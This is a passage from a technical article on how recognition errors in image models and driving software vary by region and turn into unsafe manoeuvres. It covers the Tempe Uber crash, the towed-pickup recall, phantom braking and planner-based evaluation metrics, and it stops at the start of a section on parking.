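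Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was 15 to 20 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. The systems gave one photograph of soap from Nepal labels such as "cheese", "bread" and "fast food", but gave soap in a British home mostly bathroom-related labels. DeVries and colleagues point to differences in both the objects' appearance and their surroundings, such as toothbrushes kept in homes without a bathroom.

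Some of the gap may come from the test itself. The collection names certain objects by their use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home can be a pot for keeping things cool, which most people would not call a refrigerator either. In addition, all the judges lived in the United States, though DeVries and colleagues thought this made little difference.

They traced the rest partly to how researchers gather photographs. Of the images whose location they could establish in COCO and two other large collections, far too few came from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to population. Researchers had also usually searched for images in English. Searching for "wedding" in Hindi returns quite different-looking pictures than searching in English, and the same is presumably true of "postbox".

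Newer work gives little sign that this gap has closed. *STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how well image models will do on unfamiliar data, includes a test on 1,600 photographs from the same project. Better models scored higher for every income group, but they gained more on photographs from richer homes. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) found that CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, still gave higher scores to pictures from richer homes. Describing objects by their function instead of their name considerably improved the results for poorer homes. This might help CLIP recognize the cooling pot, but it is less promising for a pillar box, because its shape doesn't show that people put letters in it.

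The visual causes also vary by object. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) compared descriptions of the photographs and found that sofas in poor and rich homes differed most in colour and texture, while kitchen sinks differed most in shape and pose. Correcting only for colour would therefore help with some objects but not others.

### German cars and American cars

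*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) identifies one dominant cause of regional failures in recognising cars, and a simple correction. The researchers trained PointRCNN, a lidar recogniser, on KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, and tested it on four other datasets, three from the United States and one from Boston and Singapore. The recogniser had to draw a three-dimensional box around each car, and a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the volume the two boxes covered together.

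The German-trained recogniser scored 11.9 out of 100 for nearby, fully visible cars in data that Waymo recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. The same design trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3. The German-trained version detected most of these cars but got their sizes wrong. Its score rose to 77.1 when the researchers gave each detected box the true car's dimensions, without moving or turning it.

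The boxes were too small because the cars in KITTI are small. Germany's best-selling car at the time was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 metres long, while the American best-seller was a Ford pickup over 5 metres long. Lidar detects only the near sides of a car, so the recogniser has to estimate the rest from its training examples. As an invented example, suppose its box lies entirely inside the true one and is 80% as long, 90% as wide and 90% as high. The overlap is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65%, and the car counts as missed. Seen from above, ignoring height, the overlap is 72% and the car counts as found. This is consistent with the German-trained recogniser's much higher score of 45.2 when boxes are compared from above.

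Wang and colleagues corrected the box sizes in three ways. The simplest was to add the difference between the average car sizes, Δ = (Δh, Δw, Δl), to every box the recogniser produced. Another was to add Δ to each labelled box in the German training data, stretch the lidar points inside to fit, and train the recogniser further on the altered scenes. This second method needs no labelled American scenes, only average car sizes, which sales figures or a vehicle registry could supply. The third was to train the recogniser further on ten labelled scenes from the new place.

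| Tested on | No correction | Δ added to output | Training data resized | Ten local scenes | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse (Miami, Pittsburgh) | 27.7 | 9.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes (Boston, Singapore) | 13.3 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Waymo (Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco) | 11.9 | 16.2 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |

Adding Δ to the output often made the results worse because the recogniser already drew somewhat larger boxes around larger cars, so the full addition made the boxes too large. Resizing the training data closed more than half of the gap on Waymo's data, and using ten local scenes closed about 80% of it. This is the clearest case of researchers narrowing a regional gap, although it may have been easy because the cars were so alike in everything but size. Correcting for average size would not help with hydrants, which may appear as a column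 in one region and a yellow plate in another.

The datasets also used different lidar models, and Waymo's recorded about ten times as many points per car as nuScenes's. Some of the loss that remains after the correction may therefore be caused by the sensors rather than the country.

### Volvo and the kangaroo

An animal can also move in an unfamiliar way. In 2017, the Large Animal Detection feature in Volvo's S90 and XC90 cars monitored the road for deer, elk and caribou, but kangaroos confused it in Australian tests. David Pickett, Volvo's technical manager in Australia, said that a kangaroo in mid-flight "actually looks like it's further away, then it lands and it looks closer", according to BBC News' *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos*.

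The Drive explains that the system judged an animal's distance by where it appeared to be standing. On a flat road, a camera at height h sees the feet of an animal at distance d along a line that slopes downwards by h/d. Software can convert the slope back into a distance as long as the feet are on the ground. If they are at height j, the line meets the road farther away, at

d′ = d × h / (h − j).

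In an invented example, a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and a kangaroo 30 metres away has its feet half a metre in the air. Software that assumes the feet are on the road would place the animal at 30 × 1.4 / 0.9, or about 47 metres. Falling half a metre takes about a third of a second, so the kangaroo would seem to come 17 metres closer in that time, at roughly 50 metres per second. That speed estimate would be useless for deciding when to brake.

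Moose keep their feet near the ground, so Volvo's tests in Sweden did not expose the system's assumption that all animals do, and the flaw went unnoticed until the car reached Australia. Volvo had good reason to test with moose, because drivers in Sweden hit about 20 of them a day, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). The same source puts car accidents involving kangaroos in Australia at 20,000 a year.

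Accounts of the mechanism differ. The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017) describes a camera that matched animal shapes to a database and a radar that measured distance. If that description is right, the problem may have been in combining the two sensors or in recognising the animal at all, because a radar reading should change little when an animal hops. Pickett also said that a kangaroo has different shapes when sitting, standing and moving (Matthews, *Kangaroos steer self-driving cars astray*, 2017). His remarks describe a problem in testing, not how often it occurred, and he did not expect it to delay driverless cars in Australia. Lidar would measure the distance directly and avoid the geometric error, but the car would still have to predict where the next hop would end.

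### Seeing the sign without knowing the rule

Since about 2025, researchers have tested whether models know the local rule attached to an object separately from whether they recognize the object. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) contains 5,053 multiple-choice questions about street scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The correct action in these scenes depends on the country. For example, turning right at a red light is generally illegal in Japan but often legal in the United States. The questions do not name the country, so the vision-language models have to infer it from number plates, signs and vehicles.

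On questions about what the scene contained, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97.0% for the United States and 16.4% for Japan. When the researchers added the relevant rule to each question, its score for Japan rose to 82.4%. They concluded that models often detect a sign, such as the Japanese stop triangle, but fail to connect it with the local rule. They sorted about 500 errors by hand. For another model, InternVL3-8B, they attributed 84% of the sampled errors for Japan and 77% of those for India to missing knowledge of local rules rather than to misreading the image.

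However, the added rule revealed part of the answer. With the rule but no picture, InternVL3-8B answered 65.5% of all the questions correctly, compared with 77.2% with both and 48.5% with neither. The test is also harder than real driving in one respect, because a car can determine its country by satellite positioning and could load the local rules. The rules would have to be correct for that country, since Ma and colleagues found that models given a mismatched rule did noticeably worse and could not detect the error. They tested only modest-sized open models, so larger commercial models may have learned more local rules.

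Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot-4K*, also found that naming objects transfers to new regions better than choosing a driving behaviour. They trained a small model on 200,000 samples from Chinese driving videos and tested it on samples from Europe, Japan and South Korea, the United States and other countries. It named the type of road user correctly in 83% to 84% of cases, close to the 86.2% of a model trained on a worldwide mix. It scored only 12% to 13% on choosing the right driving behaviour, compared with 29.5% for the mixed model.

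Several problems weaken this evidence. The road users fell into only five broad types, and a YOLO recogniser supplied the answers used for scoring, so the 83% measures agreement with another recogniser. The China-trained model's combined planning score was also higher abroad (57 to 63) than the mixed model's on its own test (51), so it is hard to say that planning as a whole got worse. Pedestrians and trucks look broadly similar everywhere, so the result does not extend to hydrants or mailboxes.

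### New places and remembered places

A system can do worse in a new city simply because it no longer benefits from having seen the streets before. In NAVSIM, a standard test for end-to-end driving, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (*Don't Test Where You Trained*, 2026) split the data again so that training and test places hardly overlapped, then compared models trained on the old and new splits, using 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training. The score, out of 100, penalises leaving the road, collisions and lack of progress.

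The three models that used sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when they had not trained on the places where they were tested. A model with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points. For the model with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points where an earlier training drive had passed in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the old division also predicted stretches of road that no camera could see. Training on the test places therefore improved the models' results there but did little for their driving in general.

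Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh from the training data. Two models lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports the opposite result from a similar experiment, where leaving out Pittsburgh slightly raised the score of a third model, DrivoR. That test included artificially re-rendered scenes away from the original car's path, whereas Poh and colleagues used only recorded scenes. The disagreement may come from the scenes or from the model, but DrivoR also showed the effect in Poh and colleagues' main comparison, where it lost 3.4 points.

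A driving model can do worse in another country both because it has not memorized the streets and because the scenes differ. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a planner trained only on Boston and tested in three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The planned path was on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's path in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres from it in Singapore. The share of plans that would have hit something rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Adapting the model to the new scenes as it drove recovered part of the loss, and in one district it cut collisions from 0.45% to 0.25%. Data for both cities come from nuScenes, whose standard split has about 85% overlap between training and test locations, so the Boston results may look better than they should because the model had memorized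 some of the streets.

Developers may be able to prepare a car for a new city's road layout without recording anyone driving there. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a planner using only the city's map, which shows the lanes, the junctions and which side of the road traffic drives on. But such a map would do little to help the car recognise an unfamiliar object, such as a local postbox.

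### One city at a time, or one model for all

Waymo enters a new country in stages. In Tokyo, it began in 2025 by collecting data with human drivers (Insurance Journal, 2025). In London, it first tested on a closed course and had local drivers cover tens of thousands of miles. It used those miles to train its software in a simulated London. Waymo (2026) then announced in April 2026 that the software had started driving in the city itself, with specialists behind the wheel. In *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, the company's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, told Koopman that sirens differ slightly from city to city and that flashing and steady lights can have different meanings. He said the London service would start in a small area with a few cars.

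Wayve argues that one model can drive almost anywhere. In *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), it reported taking a single model to 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, without retraining it or writing code for any region. According to the investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, by 2026 the count had passed 500 cities and the training data came from more than 70 countries.

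Only part of Wayve's 90-city tour was strictly "sight unseen". Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the cities, or about 13 of them, and a little data from partners for another 47%. Its own cars had also collected data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so British, American, German and Japanese signs were already in the training set. The model still coped with cities it had never seen, which is a considerable achievement, but the tour is weaker evidence of how it would handle a country with unfamiliar signs.

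When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, its model did poorly at first, then improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports a 40-fold improvement after another 400 hours. Wayve said the model was by then performing almost as well as in Britain. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that training on British, American and German data together worked better in every region than training on local data alone. In Japan, the car drove on the first day, and a month of local data doubled its performance on Wayve's internal measure, according to UKTN (2025). EVMagz reports that local data made up 1% of the training data at that stage and 2% after three months.

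Wayve reported all of these figures itself, and the multiples are hard to interpret without a starting rate. If a supervisor originally had to intervene once a mile, a 40-fold improvement would mean once every 40 miles, which is fine for supervised driving but far too often for a car with no driver. Still, the figures suggest that general driving skill carries over to new regions and that a modest amount of local data makes up much of the difference, as the ten labelled scenes did for car sizes.

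Waymo also relies on what its models learn in one place carrying over to others. Panigrahi said its shared models improve as the data become more diverse, and in October 2026 the company opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on the same day (Waymo, 2026). The companies differ more on how much checking a new place needs, largely because of who is responsible for the driving. Wayve's tour logged over 10,000 hours with a supervisor in the car, or about 110 hours per city on average. That is enough to find out whether a model can handle the roundabouts, but a local object that turns up once in a thousand hours would probably not have appeared in any given city.

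## How a wrong label becomes a wrong manoeuvre on the road

A wrong label becomes dangerous when motion prediction or the planner relies on it and no later step corrects the result. The most detailed public account of this comes from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman on 18 March 2018 as she walked across its path pushing a bicycle. Uber's label set included both pedestrians and bicyclists, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

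### Six seconds in Tempe

She was crossing Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m., at a point with street lighting but no crosswalk. The car was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, with a human operator in the driver's seat. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was in the middle of the two left-turn lanes and the car, judging by the logged speeds, was about 110 metres away. The NTSB used Uber's data to reconstruct how the software labelled her from then on.

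| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | several changes between vehicle and other | changes between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's path |
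| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software planned to pass the unknown object on the right 1.5 seconds before impact. Three tenths of a second later, it relabelled the object as a bicycle travelling in the car's own lane, and the plan to steer around it no longer worked. The software treated this as an emergency, but it was designed to hold back braking for one second. When that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed by a few miles an hour, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

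### Three rules that hid her movement

Three design rules explain why software that detected her so early had no plan to stop.

After an object's label changed, the software did not use the object's earlier positions to predict its path. At a typical walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person crosses a lane in about two and a half seconds, so the positions recorded between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact should have shown the pedestrian moving steadily towards the car's lane. The software could not use them once it had relabelled her as a bicycle. A tenth of a second later it had new positions to use, but she would have moved only about 14 centimetres in that time. It predicted that she would follow the lane, the goal it assigned to any bicycle in a traffic lane.

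The software classified her as "other" at 5.2 seconds and several more times before 2.7 seconds, and it assumed that "other" objects stay still. Each time, it predicted that she would remain outside the car's lane, so it did not treat her as an obstacle.

The software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but it could still predict their path from their measured speed as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. It never gave that label to the woman in this crash, so the rule had little direct effect on the prediction of her path. The NTSB nevertheless attributes the failure to identify her to the same gap in the design, which made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

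Discarding the history probably did the most damage, because the software restarted its prediction every time the label changed. A constant label of "bicycle" would also have been wrong, but the software would have had about three seconds of sideways movement to predict from. After the crash, Uber changed the software to use an object's previous positions even when the label changed, so a mislabelled object could still have a roughly correct predicted path.

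### When braking would have been enough

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of

d = v² / (2a).

The car was travelling at 44 mph, or about 19.7 metres per second, and Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s². At that deceleration, the car would need 19.7² / 14, or about 28 metres, to stop. It would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds at its original speed. By this calculation, braking 1.5 seconds before impact would only just have stopped it in time.

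However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. The car would travel about 25 metres in that time and another 16 before it stopped. At its original speed, it would cover those 41 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the software had to start braking at least that long before impact to stop within its own limits. At that point, it still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane, although it had first detected the woman 3.5 seconds before. Even slowing without stopping would have given her more time to leave the car's path.

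When the software recognised the emergency, about 22 metres remained, too little to stop. Immediate braking could still have reduced the impact speed, to about 35 mph under the old limits, according to a rough calculation from the logged speeds. Uber later raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 m/s³. With that limit and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. But the software in use at the time did not apply the maximum allowed braking to reduce the severity of a collision it could not prevent.

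Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and the brake module could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. The companies resolved both problems after the crash.

Uber then replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software. The company reported that this version correctly labelled the woman 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. In the simulation, controlled braking began more than 4 seconds before impact, leaving ample room to stop. Uber ran the simulation itself, using the crash its engineers had the most reason to handle correctly. Because the new software also corrected the label, the replay does not show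 whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough on its own.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB gave most weight to people and management in its official finding. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* lists the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Video showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, until about a second before impact.

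The NTSB also blamed Uber's test division for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also listed two other contributing factors: the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

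This finding is compatible with the technical account. Uber's design relied mainly on the operator to protect against a crash in an emergency, but the alert gave her a fifth of a second to react. An operator who was watching the road might have prevented the crash. In a driverless car, the software would have to recover from its own errors.

### A pickup towed backwards

Motion prediction can also fail without any known error in the label. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck in a shared centre turn lane was pulling a pickup backwards, with the pickup at an angle and partly in a Waymo car's lane. The Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, the relative speeds were low and nobody was injured.

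Waymo's safety recall covered 444 vehicles. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the company describes the defect as an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. That vehicle was a pickup whose rearmost wheels were at a large steering angle, so it stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following in its track. The filing does not mention a wrong label and lists the cause as "not reported". In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo blames a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

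Waymo has not explained the calculation behind the error. One plausible explanation is that the software predicted that the pickup would move along the line of its body, as vehicles normally do. In a hypothetical case, if the pickup travelled at 10 metres per second with its body at 15 degrees to its direction of travel, this prediction would have it drift sideways by 10 × sin 15°, or 2.6 metres, every second. The planner might then calculate that the lane would clear within a second or two, although the pickup would stay in it.

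If this is what happened, the label "vehicle" was correct but led the software to predict the wrong movement. Training on more pickups would not have helped much unless some were being towed at an angle. The second collision also shows a risk of shared software, since every car in a fleet can make the same error until the developer corrects it. Waymo began updating its cars on 20 December and finished on 12 January, about a month before it filed the recall.

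### Braking for nothing

The opposite error, often called phantom braking, is to brake for a hazard that isn't there. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking by Tesla cars. Its opening document, *ODI Resume* (2022), lists 354 complaints over nine months and estimates that 416,000 cars were affected. That figure had risen to 695,000 by the time NHTSA closed the inquiry. The closing document, *ODI Resume* (2026), is dated 29 June 2026, and Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the announcement on 2 July.

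The inquiry covered Tesla's driver assistance, including adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but not the separate emergency braking function. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. That range runs from gentle braking (1.5 m/s²) to an emergency stop (9 m/s²). Many incidents happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator.

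NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the inquiry because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It found that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicles behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. The agency expressly did not conclude that the cars had no safety defect. Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 up to the closing date. Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022, but NHTSA also noticed that complaints rose around related news coverage, so complaint counts are an imperfect measure of how often the cars braked.

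The cause is uncertain. Some of Tesla's data fitted the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A recogniser may have mistaken shadows for obstacles, and the car no longer had radar to check against, but NHTSA does not identify a specific recognition error. Much less information is public about this case than about Tempe, where investigators could follow each label.

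### Why suppressing false alarms causes misses

Uber built in the one-second suppression period because it was worried about this kind of false alarm. Its experimental software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and sudden braking or swerving could itself cause a crash. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the cars were driving themselves. The NTSB does not give the reasons, so it is unclear how many followed unnecessary braking.

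Suppose software gives every object ahead a danger score and brakes when the score exceeds a threshold. In this invented example, harmless objects average 0 and real hazards average 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Harmless objects that trigger braking | Real hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
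| 3 | 0.1% | 84.1% |

If there is one real hazard per thousand objects, a threshold of 1 causes about 159 false alarms for every real hazard. Raising it to 3 leaves only one or two, but the car then misses most real hazards. Reducing one kind of error increases the other because the scores of harmless objects and real hazards overlap. If a better recogniser raised the average score of real hazards from 2 to 4, a threshold of 2 would cause false alarms for only 2.3% of harmless objects and miss only 2.3% of real hazards.

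Developers also have to weigh the harm from missing a hazard against the harm from a false alarm. If p is the probability that a hazard is real, braking is worthwhile when p × (harm from a miss) exceeds (1 − p) × (harm from a false alarm). If a miss would do 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, braking is justified at any probability above about 1%. The harm depends on the situation, because a sudden stop is more dangerous with a lorry close behind than on an empty road.

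Waiting for confirmation involves a similar trade-off. If the car waits a second before braking, it avoids reacting to false detections that disappear in that time, but at 44 mph it also gets nearly 20 metres closer to a real hazard. Uber removed the suppression period after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it had also changed other parts of the software and was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. At that speed, the car needs only about 9 metres to stop at full braking, so it can wait longer before deciding.

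A car can brake early with less risk if it brakes gently. If the car in Tempe had braked at 2 m/s² for the last three seconds, then at the moment of the actual collision it would have been about 13 mph slower and about 9 metres short of the impact point. Braking this gently for a false alarm would annoy passengers but would be less likely than hard braking to cause a rear-end collision. The software in Tempe would not have triggered even gentle braking at that point, because it did not predict that the car's path would cross the pedestrian's.

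Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measured the two errors separately for three combinations of recogniser and tracking software. The table gives their results for cars in nuScenes, counted in tracks. A track is one object or phantom followed over time.

| System | False alarms | Critical false alarms | Misses | Critical misses |
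|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 4,816 | 3,252 | 696 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 3,468 | 3,554 | 764 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 454 | 3,865 | 919 |

BEVFusion, the only one of the three systems to use cameras as well as lidar, had less than a tenth of AB3DMOT's false alarms but 19% more misses. The results are consistent with the trade-off but don't isolate it, because the systems differ in design and the same confidence threshold of 0.1 may be stricter for one than for another.

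Kaul and colleagues counted a miss as critical if avoiding the object would at some point have required braking at 4 m/s² or more. For a false alarm, they calculated the braking needed in each frame to avoid the phantom object, then multiplied the average by the time the phantom lasted. They counted the false alarm as critical if this total, the unnecessary slowing, was at least 2.5 m/s. One phantom about 25 metres ahead lasted 19 seconds and reached a total of 7.2 m/s, even though the braking required at any one moment was moderate.

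These totals are hypothetical. The worst phantom scored 200 metres per second, far above the speed of any car on the road. The calculation also ignores lanes, so it includes many objects that pose no threat. Roughly 90% of the cars counted as critical misses were outside the test car's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend the metrics for selecting errors to examine, not for certifying that a system is safe.

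### Scoring recognition by its effect on the plan

Standard recognition scores penalise a missed car in a distant car park about as much as a missed car directly ahead. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed measuring how much an error changes the automated car's plan. They trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. The planner uses a map and the boxes around nearby objects to estimate the probability that the car will be in each small square of road at quarter-second intervals over about four seconds.

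To score a recogniser, the researchers run this planner once with the correct boxes and once with the recogniser's boxes. Their metric, PKL, adds up

p × ln(p / q)

over all squares and moments, where p is the probability with the correct boxes and q the probability with the recogniser's. If the boxes are perfect, the score is zero.

Suppose a simplified planner chooses between driving on and stopping, and gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% when the boxes are correct. If a phantom object ahead of the car changes these to 20% and 80%, the score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If a phantom behind the car changes them only to 89% and 11%, the score is about 0.0005. A standard metric may count the two phantoms equally.

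Philion and colleagues found that the error with the highest PKL score in a leading recogniser's results was a false detection just in front of the car, which made a truck ahead appear to be moving backwards. The planner predicted that the car would stop when it should have continued. PKL also penalised errors in an object's orientation more heavily than the standard nuScenes score did, which is relevant to cases like the towed pickup.

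An online survey asked people which errors were more dangerous in 75 scenes where PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed. In 79% of the 730 responses, people agreed with PKL. This suggests that PKL matches human judgement, though some participants seem to have misunderstood the task. The survey did not test whether a recogniser with a better PKL score leads to fewer crashes.

PKL cannot measure the effect of the kind of labelling error made in Tempe, because its planner receives the outlines of the boxes without their labels. A recogniser that drew a perfect box around a pedestrian but labelled it "vehicle" would get a perfect score. PKL can measure the effect of misses, phantoms and misplaced boxes, but to cover wrong labels it would need a planner that uses labels, as the car's real software does.

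The scores also depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), a later proposal of this type, warns that scores from different planners are not comparable and recommends verifying the planner before using it to evaluate anything else. A cautious planner might stop for a phantom object that a less cautious one would ignore, which would give the same recogniser two different scores.

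Other researchers include the consequences of errors in the score without running a planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only visible objects that matter for the car's path and scores each box by the position of its corners instead of its centre. *EPSM* (2025) combines the risk from object-detection errors with the risk from lane-detection errors, because a misplaced lane line can change which objects are in the way. Both address the problem that a recogniser with a high overall score can still make a dangerous error.

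*MoDitector* (2025) uses simulated driving to find which part of a system is at fault. It counts a planner error when the planned path hits an object that the earlier stages detected. By a similar test, the fault for most of the approach in Tempe would lie in recognition and prediction, not in Uber's planner, because the planner's path avoided everything the earlier stages predicted.

Better recognition does not reliably improve the car's decisions. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same recogniser on low-resolution and high-resolution versions of each image and passed the results to several planners and controllers. In most frames, the resolution made no difference to the decision. Where it affected the outcome, the higher resolution made the outcome worse in 34% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset and system.

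In one example, the recogniser detected a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software misjudged its position from the single camera image, placed it in the path and braked hard. Standard scoring would count the detection as an improvement because the bus was real. Across the 850 nuScenes scenes tested, using high resolution for every frame did not reliably reduce braking errors. Using it only on an ideal choice of frames, at most one in five, would have reduced them by 31%, but this required knowing in advance which frames would benefit.

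Cong and Luong evaluated single decisions, so they did not measure whether the car would recover in the next frame. They also used recognisers trained on COCO without further training on road scenes. A system designed around better distance measurements might make fewer of these errors. Still, their results are a reason to test recognition together with the software that uses it.

### Whether end-to-end systems avoid the problem

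An end-to-end system can avoid some of the faults that contributed to the Tempe crash. If its parts pass learned numerical descriptions to each other instead of a single label, no engineer has to write a rule for what happens when the label changes. The system could keep both possibilities for a pillar box scored at 42% hydrant and 38% pole, and a small change in the scores would not have to change the plan abruptly. However, many of these systems still identify objects. *DriveMamba* (2026), for instance, reports results on object detection and motion prediction as well as planning.

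Planners can also learn faulty rules during training. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a published driving model to a new vehicle and city by training it on recordings of human drivers. The planner learned to slow down when the car's acceleration showed that the driver had started braking. This worked well on the recordings because drivers usually brake for a reason. But when the software is driving, no human brakes first, so the planner has to respond to the scene itself.

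The researchers detected this shortcut by changing the acceleration reading but not the camera images. To correct it, they set the reading to zero in half of the training examples and added random noise in the others.

They also found that a planner could score better in a standard test and drive worse. Further training to improve the planner's score for complete planned paths raised that score from 0.698 to 0.809, but when the planner controlled a simulated car, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The car follows only the first part of each plan before making a new one. A plan that starts slightly too fast may score well as a whole, but repeating that start can make the car much too fast. If the car made a new plan every half second and each one added 0.2 metres per second too much (an invented figure), it would be 2 metres per second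 too fast after five seconds.

Zhu and colleagues then trained the planner on the results of following its plans step by step, rewarding it for keeping its speed changes close to those of human drivers. This raised the success rate to 95.2%. The tests used generated video, so the figure does not measure success on real roads, and the study did not compare end-to-end systems with modular ones. It does indicate that developers who remove hand-written rules still have to find and correct the rules a system learns.

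These errors may be harder to find after a crash, because a pure end-to-end network may keep no record of labels like the one investigators used in Tempe. Investigators would have to replay the scene and change one input at a time, as Zhu and colleagues did with the acceleration reading.

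## Recognition errors in parking and stopping at the kerb

A car travelling at 8 mph and braking at 7 m/s², the limit in Uber's software, stops in less than a metre. Unlike the car in Tempe, cars that are parking or dropping someone off therefore seldom run out of time to brake. Their errors mostly concern where they may stop and which objects they may touch.

### What each mistake costs

Britain has no general rule against parking beside a fire hydrant, so a car following British rules could mistake every pillar box for a hydrant and still take the space. California restricts parking near hydrants, so a car that mistakes a mailbox for a hydrant there may pass up a legal space. The reverse mistake is worse, because the car may park illegally beside a hydrant.

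| Object at the kerb | What the car concludes | What the car may do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | It is a hydrant | Pass up a legal space | A longer search or a longer walk |
| Hydrant | It is a mailbox | Park beside it | No access for firefighters, perhaps a fine |
| Either one | Nothing is there | Drive into it | Damage to the car and the object |
| Either one | It is harmless to touch | Drive into it | Damage to the car and the object |

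*Section 22514* of the California Vehicle Code (2024) prohibits stopping or parking within 15 feet (4.6 metres) of a fire hydrant. The rule applies on both sides, so a car that mistakes a mailbox for a hydrant can wrongly rule out about 9 metres of kerb, enough for two small cars. Cities may shorten the distance, and a car may stop closer if a licensed driver is in the front seat and can move it immediately. A Tesla owner waiting at the wheel would meet that condition, but a driverless taxi apparently would not, even if its software could drive away just as fast.

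Blocking a hydrant does harm only if firefighters need it while the car is there, so the harm is hard to estimate. Driverless cars have got in firefighters' way. In August 2023, the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) put the number of written fire department reports of interference that year at about 50, but it did not link them to hydrants.

### When the car should drive on

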